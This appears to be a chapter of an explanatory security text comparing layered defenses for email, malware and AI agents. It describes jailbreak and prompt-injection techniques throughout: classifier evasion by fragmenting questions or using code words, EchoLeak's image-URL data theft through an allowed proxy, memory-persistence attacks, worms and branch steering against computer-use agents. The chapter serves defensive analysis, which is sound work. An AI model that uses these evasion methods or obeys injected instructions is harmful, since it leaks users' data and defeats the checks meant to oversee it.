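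## Layered defenses and when their failures coincide

An attacker with a verified account or a hijacked mailbox passes every identity check, so defenders also need checks that use other evidence. Mail providers and antivirus firms run several kinds of checks in a row, and an attack has to get past all of them. The value of each layer depends on how many attacks it catches that the others miss.

### One email and one file

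Suppose a hijacked home computer sends a prize scam. Before receiving any text, the recipient's mail server checks the computer's internet address against blocklists and may refuse the connection. If it accepts, it runs the authentication checks described earlier, using the records of the domain named in the message. A content filter then compares the wording, layout and images with past spam. Another program looks up the history of each linked site and may open the page in an isolated browser to see whether it asks for a card number. Some providers repeat this check when the recipient clicks, because a scammer can put up the fake page after the email arrives. If the message still reaches inboxes, the first reports from recipients help the provider remove the other copies.

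A spammer can't beat all of these layers with one simple trick. Rewording the email with a language model, for example, doesn't change the sending computer's bad record or the page behind the link. But a spammer who breaks into a small firm's mailbox and links to a page on a popular file-sharing service can beat several layers at once. The message passes the blocklist, the authentication checks and the check of the site's history, because the firm and the service both have good reputations. Only the content filter, an inspection of the page itself and the recipients can still stop the scam.

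A malicious file goes through a similar series of checks. When a user downloads it, the browser checks where it came from, who signed it and how many other people have it. The antivirus program scans the contents for known malicious code and uses a trained model to look for patterns associated with malware. If the file still runs, a behavior monitor watches for actions such as rapidly encrypting documents. Such behavior is harder to disguise than code, but the monitor can observe it only after the program has started.

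A single attack can also defeat these layers together. In 2020, attackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and put a backdoor in an update, which the company distributed to as many as 18,000 customers. The file came from the right site with the company's valid signature, contained no known malware, and lay idle for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers.

### How misses multiply

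*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, the calculation is simple:

combined miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

Three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks then miss only 0.1 percent together, or one attack in 1,000.

Now suppose that one attack in 20 defeats all three layers, while each layer still misses 10 percent overall. Each must then miss about 5.3 percent of the remaining attacks, and

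combined miss rate = 5% + 95% × (5.3%)³ ≈ 5.01%

That is 50 times the rate if the layers failed independently, even though each layer's results are the same when it is tested alone. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would still leave the rate at 5 percent.

Layers can fail together even if nothing connects them. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985, for separately written versions of the same program, that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let *θ* be the chance that a particular attack gets past a layer. For two layers that find the same attacks hard but otherwise fail independently,

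combined miss rate = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every attack is equally hard to catch. Otherwise, multiplying the two miss rates gives too low an answer.

Attackers can also work on one layer at a time. If three independent layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, a random attack gets through all three one time in 1,000. But if each refusal reveals which layer caused it, and the attacker can fix one part of the attack without spoiling the rest, the attacker needs an average of ten tries per layer, or 30 in total. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites an experiment in which McKenzie and colleagues beat a series of AI safeguards one stage at a time. Defenders can make this harder by giving the same refusal no matter which layer blocked the attempt.

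False alarms, however, usually increase with each added layer. If any of three layers can block a message and each wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless mail, together they block about 3 percent of it, unless their mistakes fall on the same messages. Spam filters reduce this problem by combining evidence from several checks into one score, so one weak sign isn't enough to block a message.

### The layers around a model

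Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes a similar series of defenses that developers now use for AI agents. Developers train the model to refuse forbidden requests and to give outside text less authority than the user. Classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs. The program that runs the agent can check each tool call before carrying it out and ask the user to approve risky actions.

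Output classifiers are especially useful against jailbreaks, because instructions for making a nerve agent are forbidden no matter who asks or how. Human confirmation doesn't help against them, because the attacker would be the one confirming.

With injections, the user is the victim and would want to stop a bad action, but the action may look ordinary. For example, forwarding an email is harmless if the user wanted it but leaks data if a stranger did. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, reports that agents are easier to attack than models that only have to withhold dangerous information, probably because it is easier to tell a model never to do something than to do it only sometimes.

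Users also check requests less carefully when they have to approve many of them. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user would see a malicious request about once every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through approval requests may provide only an illusion of oversight.

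In June 2025, Google described its layers of defense for Gemini, the assistant in Gmail and its other office products. Google trains the model on examples of prompt injections. Classifiers search emails and files for malicious instructions and remove them before Gemini uses the text. Reminders added around outside content tell the model to keep to the user's task. Other code removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and blocks images from outside addresses, since a request for an image can carry stolen data to an attacker's server. Gemini asks users to confirm some actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and notifies them when Google has blocked an attack.

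The training, the classifiers and the reminders all depend on a model interpreting the hostile text correctly, so one persuasive note might defeat all three. The rule against outside images works however the model interprets the text. In December 2025, Google added another kind of check for the agent in its Chrome browser. A second Gemini model checks each proposed action against the user's goal, but it receives only a description of the action, not the web page. An instruction hidden on the page therefore can't reach the second model directly.

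Google's descriptions of its defenses include no figure for how many attacks get past all of them. Its Model Armor detector did little to stop the adaptive attacks described earlier, but the agent in those tests had no link removal or confirmation step, so the result is weak evidence about how well the defenses work together.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented layers around a model are Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Its "constitution" lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of example questions and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate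 them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input, while the other scores the model's answer word by word as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports showed a method that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave. One method seemed to succeed, but a programming error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered a stop. Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions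 also exposes a gap. The most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions under the stricter standard of full detail.

The prototype would also have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, while raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 percent.

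Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of the participants' prompts. An unrestricted model gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them, a figure that is probably low because people had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Training the model to refuse reduced this to 14 percent, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The output classifier therefore stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers, which is more useful to know than its accuracy alone.

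The public did better than the invited testers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike a criminal, they had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week.

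*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited the gap between the two classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden question through harmless material and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, which a classifier that reads only the answer can't interpret. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

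This required 50 percent more computing, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. In the final system, that check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model writing the answer. The probe adds almost no computing because the model has already produced that activity. It passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then decides by combining both scores.

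The table compares the designs. A bypass counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. The compute figures are relative to the first row, and the last column is the share of real traffic refused.

| Design | Computing cost | Attack queries | High-risk bypasses | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
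| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In about 1,736 hours of attacks, people found one bypass, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The final system is clearly cheaper to run than the first design, but it is less certain that it is more robust. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four bypasses on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable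 effort.

Any layer of the mail stack can block a message, but in a two-stage system like this one, the larger classifier never examines an exchange that the probe has passed, so the probe's misses are final. Anthropic can make the probe oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage only adds some computation. The larger classifier then clears more than 99 percent of what the probe flags.

The low refusal rate may not carry over to other subjects. Few customers need to know how to make a nerve agent, but security professionals ask for much of the same help as criminals. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wider "safety margin" than before, so they also block harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Someone claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its release in June 2026, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic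 Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5. The company also says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

### Measuring failures that coincide

Most of the layers around a model are also language models reading the same text, so they could easily share blind spots. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a good defense should block. The layers were a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and four language models acting as judges.

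Yang converts each result into a number of equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = log(combined miss rate) / log(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The score is 2 for two independent layers and 1 for two equally accurate layers that always fail together.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Combined, if independent | Combined, measured | Equivalent layers |
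|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The second judge added about a third of a layer of protection, while the rules added a full layer. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. An OpenAI model paired with a DeepSeek model provided between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, depending on how one counts actions that a judge refers to a human.

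One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if a person stops all 47 and 9.8 percent if none are stopped. A stack can therefore look excellent on paper because its miss rate was calculated for a careful reviewer whom the company doesn't have.

Fixed rules are a good second layer only where someone has written rules for the threat. Yang's rules missed 53 percent of dangerous actions involving cloud computing and similar systems. Adding a set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's overall misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. On another research team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges failed together much more often. In these tests, nobody adapted attacks to the defenses, and an attacker who knows the rules can evade them.

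Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers, but against jailbreak defenses. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. These included a guard model (a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers), two probes, a filter for unnatural text and a system prompt that encourages refusal. The researchers attacked the protected model with 100 harmful requests and also tried 100 harmless prompts, each written to resemble one of the harmful ones.

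| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |
| The six others | 57% | 82% |

Adding six layers to the guard model stopped at most one more attack in 100, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Ordinary questions would trigger fewer refusals, but adding the layers would still be a bad trade. Part of the increase came from layers interfering with each other, since the full stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no layer refused on its own.

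Each of the six other safeguards, used alone, let between 65 and 75 percent of attacks succeed. Multiplying those rates predicts that 14 percent of attacks would succeed against all six together, but 57 percent did. Most of these layers did almost nothing against this attacker, so their failures coincided without any particular shared flaw. Even the guard model let 19 percent of attacks through when the researchers switched to a different attack method with a much smaller budget.

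Alotaibi and Ahmed also examined why the layers failed on the same requests. Controlling for how readily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71 percent of the overlap on Vicuna and 34 percent on Llama 2, which refuses more often. This is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. It suggests that strengthening the model itself may help more than adding another filter, because no filter has to catch a request that the model reliably refuses.

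Attackers also differ in skill, which has the same effect. In the contest against an email assistant described earlier, between 32 and 60 percent of teams beat each single defense at the hardest level. Seventeen percent beat all four defenses at once, compared with the 4 or 5 percent expected if those successes had been independent, presumably because a team that can beat one defense is good at beating others.

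A defensive layer can be a neural network and still add protection if it uses different evidence from the other layers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers, and used less computation. But probes can still miss attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a probe on Vicuna caught 89 percent of plainly worded harmful requests and none of those an attacker had optimized. Anthropic's probe used every layer of a much larger model and far more training data.

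For an agent, these results favor a fixed rule on tool calls over a second model that reads the same web page. Chrome's reviewer falls between these two, since it is a similar model with different input. Separating it from the page should make its failures less likely to coincide with the agent's, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of this.

### The dispute over commercial guardrails

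Many companies sell guardrails, which are usually classifiers that a customer puts around someone else's model. Schulhoff, who runs contests in attacking AI systems and took part in the study of 12 defenses, thinks most of these products are nearly worthless. A vendor runs an automated attack on the customer's model, which always finds a weakness, and then sells the customer a classifier to stop such attacks. The vendor may advertise that the classifier catches 99 percent of attacks, but usually tests it on old prompts written to fool other systems. In Schulhoff's live contests, guardrails slowed participants down but didn't make them give up. Guardrails may also make buyers overconfident.

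Schulhoff adds that many buyers have little to protect. A customer-service chatbot without tools or private data can hardly do any damage, and a user who wants forbidden text from it can get it elsewhere. Companies whose agents do have such access should spend the money on expertise and on restricting permissions. (Schulhoff sells courses and testing, and so has an interest in where that money goes.)

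The criticism of vendors' tests is right, as the adaptive attacks on detectors showed, but two of the other arguments are weaker. Schulhoff points out that a model can receive more possible prompts than there are atoms in the universe, so even a 99 percent catch rate leaves an enormous number of successful attacks. The number of possible spam emails is just as large, though, and spam filters work well. A defense's strength depends on how long an attacker needs to find an attack that works. The evidence from contests is also weaker, because contestants keep trying to break guardrails, while a criminal can move on to an easier target.

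Defenders of guardrails reply that even a weak layer forces attackers to make more attempts, and each attempt can leave a trace. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that an automated attack beat Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 but needed some 660,000 queries, from accounts that were exempt from bans. UK AISI therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. If each attempt had one chance in 1,000 of leading to a ban, an attacker who needed 500 attempts on one account would have a 61 percent chance of finishing, while one who needed 660,000 would have practically none. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, but that also costs money and creates a pattern.

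This reply works best for jailbreaks of a closed model, where every attempt passes through the developer's servers. It is much weaker for injections, which attackers can test in private, perhaps even against a copy of the guardrail. Traces also help only if someone reviews them, and a small company that bought its guardrail may have no one to do that.

Whether a company should buy a guardrail depends on what its existing defenses miss. If an agent reads a million emails and web pages, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and the model resists 98 percent of them, then two of the 100 injections succeed. A guardrail that catches half of those prevents one, and at the false positive rate of 0.17 percent used earlier, it also blocks about 1,700 harmless items. If each of those costs a dollar of someone's time, the company spends about $1,700 in staff time to prevent one successful injection. That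 is worthwhile for an agent that can pay a $129,000 invoice, but not for one that summarizes news.

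## Limiting what a successful attack can do

A guardrail is worth having only if the agent can do serious damage, so a company can also protect itself by giving the agent less power. This approach, called containment, can work even when every filter has missed the attack. Malware defenders combined it with detection long before anyone built AI agents.

### Programs with fewer powers

A program on a traditional desktop computer can do almost anything its user can. A free screensaver can read the user's tax records, alter other files and send data to any server. If the antivirus program doesn't recognize it as malware, little else will stop it.

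Phones restrict programs much more. Each app runs in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can open its own files but not those of other apps. It also needs the user's permission to use the camera, contacts or location. A malicious flashlight app can still show unwanted ads, but it can't open a banking app's files. Signed code and curated stores also limit which programs can run. An iPhone normally runs only software with a signature that Apple accepts. Apple reviews apps before offering them in its store and can remove them later.

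All of these measures have gaps. Reviewers miss some malicious apps, and users grant permissions to apps that give a plausible reason. Thieves who target bank customers on Android often ask for the accessibility permission, which exists to help people with disabilities and lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Still, the thief has to get an app onto the phone and then get the access it needs to do harm.

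### The end of the malicious macro

Microsoft's decision to block macros is an example of a defender removing a capability that attackers rely on. Macros are small programs inside Office documents that automate tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. Criminals used them to install malware. Office needed the user's permission to run a macro, so criminals persuaded recipients to give it, for example by claiming in the document that its contents would otherwise stay hidden.

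Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an older kind of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block the main kind by default in files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, someone who opens such a file now sees a banner saying that Microsoft has blocked the macros because the source is untrusted. The banner's button opens an article about the risks instead of running the macro. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft suspended the rollout in early July 2022 and then resumed it.

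Attackers began to abandon macros before the block was fully in place. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that their use of macro attachments fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, the number of campaigns using container files (archives and disk images) or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175 percent. Attackers could use containers to bypass the block because Office recognizes a file from the internet by a mark that Windows attaches to downloads, and the mark went onto the container but not onto the document inside.

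The table follows the attackers' methods through 2023, using figures from IBM's threat researchers for that year.

| Method | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Office documents with macros | Spam using them fell 93% in a year, with almost none after March 2023 |
| Disk images | Spread in 2022; the most common type made up only 3% of archive attachments in 2023 |
| Web page attachments that assemble malware in the browser | Down 96% in a year |
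| OneNote notebooks with embedded files | Large campaigns in early 2023, very few after Microsoft blocked dangerous file types in April |
| Links, in the email or in an attached PDF | Increasingly common in 2023 |

Macros and disk images were easy to give up because hardly anyone needs to receive them from a stranger. But IBM considers it infeasible to block every email that contains a link or PDF, since honest senders use them all the time, so defenders have to judge these emails one by one.

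These figures count emails and campaigns, not infected computers, so they don't show how much harm the block prevented. Some of the new methods did work. In 2023, IBM saw several campaigns infect computers with Qakbot, a program that has led to ransomware attacks. But attackers lost an easy method that had worked for years and found nothing as dependable. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes attackers experimenting constantly after the block, without all adopting any single technique.

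### Meta's Rule of Two

Because an agent logs in as its user, it often has the same broad powers as an old desktop program. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. A company therefore has to decide which powers the agent needs and which combinations are dangerous.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Until developers can reliably detect injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

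- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox's contents to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders and never sees the message. Without B, it has no private data to steal. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients or must show the user each draft first.

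The rule is easy to apply while an agent is still being designed, but the options may be unattractive. An email assistant is of little use without access to private mail, and Meta suggests that version only for a test environment. An assistant that reads only mail from trusted senders ignores new customers, and an attacker who hijacks a trusted sender's mailbox can still reach it. That mostly leaves limiting the messages the assistant can send.

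Some tasks fit better. Meta describes a research agent that browses freely in an isolated browser where the user isn't logged in to anything, and a coding agent that can change internal systems but reads only material from approved authors. An agent may also switch between such setups within a session, for example by searching the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

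Meta lists what the rule doesn't cover, including the agent's own mistakes, users who approve a warning blindly and false information in an answer. The rule also doesn't distinguish an agent that can send any email to anyone from one that can send only calendar replies. Two properties can be enough for some harm, since an injection can still make an agent without private data post spam.

### CaMeL, step by step

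CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but controls how data moves between them. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have been able to edit.

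CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The planning model writes a plan from the user's request and never sees the notes. The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

| Step | Who or what does it | What an injection in the notes can change |
|---|---|---|
| Write a short program listing every step | Planning model | Nothing |
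| Open the notes | Interpreter | Nothing |
| Find the document's name and Bob's address | Quarantined model | The name and the address |
| Fetch the document | Interpreter | Which document it fetches |
| Check whether this document may go to this address | Policy, in ordinary code | The values it checks, but not the rule |
| Send the email, refuse or ask the user | Interpreter | Nothing, unless the user approves a bad request |

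Suppose the notes contain an order to delete the user's files. Even if the quarantined model follows the order, the attack fails, because that model can't delete anything and the planning model has already written a program without that step.

A cleverer injection gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then run as planned but send the document to the attacker. An earlier design by Willison, which also used two models, had this weakness. CaMeL addresses it by labeling each piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, explains that the labels record where the data came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A policy might allow the email only if the address belongs to someone the user already trusts and that person may read the document, and otherwise refuse or ask the user.

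CaMeL doesn't need to recognize hostile text, so attackers can't add a step to the plan by rewording an injection hundreds of times, as they did to beat most of the detectors described earlier.

### Security scores and unfinished tasks

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in the standard tests, but it can leave many ordinary tasks unfinished. *AgentSys* (2026) reports results for CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the test set Nasr and colleagues also used. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 30.7 percent to zero, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 63.5 to 30.0 percent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

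Other results look better. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the original system's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67 percent. Scores vary with the policies and the model that writes the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Without those checks, an attacker still can't add steps to the plan but can swap the address.

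Many tasks fail because the planning model has to write its program before it has seen any data. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the planner can't know what the steps will be, whereas an ordinary agent can read the list and then follow it. Other restrictive designs have the same problem. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for security. AgentDojo may understate the loss. *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses tasks that change along the way, found that every defense it tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced task completion.

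Stronger models write better plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks shared by several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found a new weakness, which is that a group of agents can leak data even when each agent follows CaMeL's rules. In one test, a user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first agent's planner never saw the injection, but that agent put the summary into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent's planner treated the whole text as a command from its user, so it also emailed the data to the outside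 address.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately to the next agent, so the second planner never reads the summary. The table shows attack success rates for several agents on a version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
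| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows don't show that strong models no longer need CaMeL, because the tests used stock attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the test more than the model's resistance to adaptive attackers. They also ran all of the tests without security policies, so the zeros show only that attackers couldn't add steps to the plan. Attackers may still have been able to tamper with the data in it.

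Other researchers have built systems that are less strict than CaMeL so that agents can get more work done. SecureClaw lets the agent choose each step as it goes, and it completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, with a low attack success rate. *Kairos* (2026), another system that enforces security outside the model, completed about 85 percent of harmless tasks on two of three agents but only 32 percent on the third. It held attack success below 3 percent on all three.

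Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL's labels can miss some leaks. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. If a variable keeps its original value only when a bank balance is high, anyone who learns the value learns something about the balance, yet the variable isn't marked secret. This problem is less urgent than a swapped address because the planner never reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can't directly write such a program. Garby and colleagues' own agent tracks these cases and comes with computer-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL run without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

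Whether a company should accept the lost work depends on what an attack would cost it. If each completed task is worth $2, the GPT-4o-mini results imply that CaMeL costs $670 in lost work per 1,000 tasks. If a successful injection would cost $129,000, the average loss from business email fraud, CaMeL breaks even when about one task in 59,000 contains an injection. If a successful injection would cost only $100, CaMeL breaks even when one task in 46 contains one.

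### Attacks that follow the plan

Containment is hardest for agents that operate a computer the way a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. A policy can restrict a tool that sends email because its effect is clear, but a click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many situations in advance. For example, a plan might have the agent close a cookie notice if one is visible and otherwise continue. Their plans averaged about 40 such branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models without this protection.

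An attacker can't add a branch to the plan but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement, which led to the attacker's website. They suggest comparing the screen with the page's underlying code or consulting a second model, but they found ways around both checks. So defenders who have isolated the planner still need to detect attacks in whatever the agent sees, and that detection will make its usual errors.

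An attack can also do harm without any tool call. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. An agent that summarizes the PDF may repeat the instruction, and an employee may follow it. The phishing message in Bunq's banking app, described earlier, worked similarly. Neither the Rule of Two nor CaMeL prevents this, because both control the agent's actions but not what it tells the user.

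A distorted answer may not matter much if the user can check it, but it matters more when the user relies on the agent because checking would take too long, as with a comparison of 40 suppliers. Developers can remove links from answers and show the source of each statement. After that, the defense depends on the user's judgment, as it does when a scam email reaches the inbox. However, people may trust their own assistant more than a stranger's email.

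### Later chances to stop an attack

After an injection takes over a model, the attacker usually needs further steps to reach their goal. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide such attacks into seven stages, adapting a scheme that security experts use for conventional break-ins. They call the hostile text "promptware" because it can behave like malware.

In the first stage, the text reaches the model. In the second, it overcomes the model's restrictions, which Brodt and colleagues call jailbreaking even when the text comes from a stranger rather than the user. In the third, it gets the model to identify the data and tools within reach. Filters and training work mainly against the first two stages. The table lists the last four stages, with one defense that Brodt and colleagues discuss for each.

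| Stage | What the attack does | Possible defense | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Saves its instructions so that they return in later sessions | Ask the user before changing the agent's memory | Some time |
| Command and control | Has the agent fetch new orders from the internet | Clear the memory that tells it to do so | Saved context |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other tools, agents or people | Allow only the tools that each step needs | Some flexibility |
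| Action | Steals data, spends money or runs code | Run the action in a sandbox | Functions that the sandbox forbids |

In March 2024, researchers demonstrated a worm that made email assistants copy it into outgoing messages, which then infected the recipients' assistants. That October, another demonstration planted a memory in ChatGPT that told it to keep checking a GitHub page for new instructions, so an attacker could change the goal long after the first injection. Limits on outgoing messages would have contained the worm, and a rule against saving memories from web pages would have kept the second attack from lasting.

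Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 involved an attack with four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. They chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the increase doesn't show that ordinary attacks have become longer. It probably reflects how much more agents could do by then, since an attack can't persist in an agent that has no memory.

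### EchoLeak

An attack doesn't have to pass through every stage. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email, without the victim clicking anything. The research team Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past several defenses in a row. The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. Later, when an employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions, putting confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter meant to remove outside links missed one way of writing them. The employee's program then tried to load the image automatically, which would send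 the address, including the confidential information, to the attacker.

The last barrier was that the program would load images only from approved addresses, which did not include the attacker's server. But the list did include a Microsoft service that fetched pages from other sites on request, and the attack used that service to reach the server.

Copilot had all three properties in the Rule of Two. It read strangers' emails, could open private files, and could communicate with the outside by displaying images, which a developer might not think of as communication. The email was written well enough to get past the detector, and the attack then got through two specific gaps in the containment. Microsoft could close such gaps on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. It finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, and found no evidence that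 anyone had used the attack against a real victim.

Exceptions to a rule seem to be a common weak point. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent. The agent could send customer data only to approved domains, but one of them had expired, and researchers showed that an attacker could buy it for $5. Like the disk images that carried macros past Microsoft's block, the attack used something the rule still allowed. A list of approved domains therefore needs upkeep, and so do CaMeL's policies. Tallam and Miller expect those policies to become inconsistent in a company with hundreds of tools unless someone manages them centrally.

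### Approval fatigue

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, most of these systems prompt the user for approval, and users who get too many prompts stop reading them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies. Even experts make mistakes, as the security researcher Troy Hunt did in early 2025 when he fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

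For years, Microsoft Office prompted users to choose whether to run a macro, and attackers learned to write documents that persuaded them to agree. Macro attacks fell sharply when a change to Office removed the easy way to agree. This suggests forbidding agents from taking actions that legitimate tasks hardly ever require, such as sending a password to a new address, instead of asking users to approve them.

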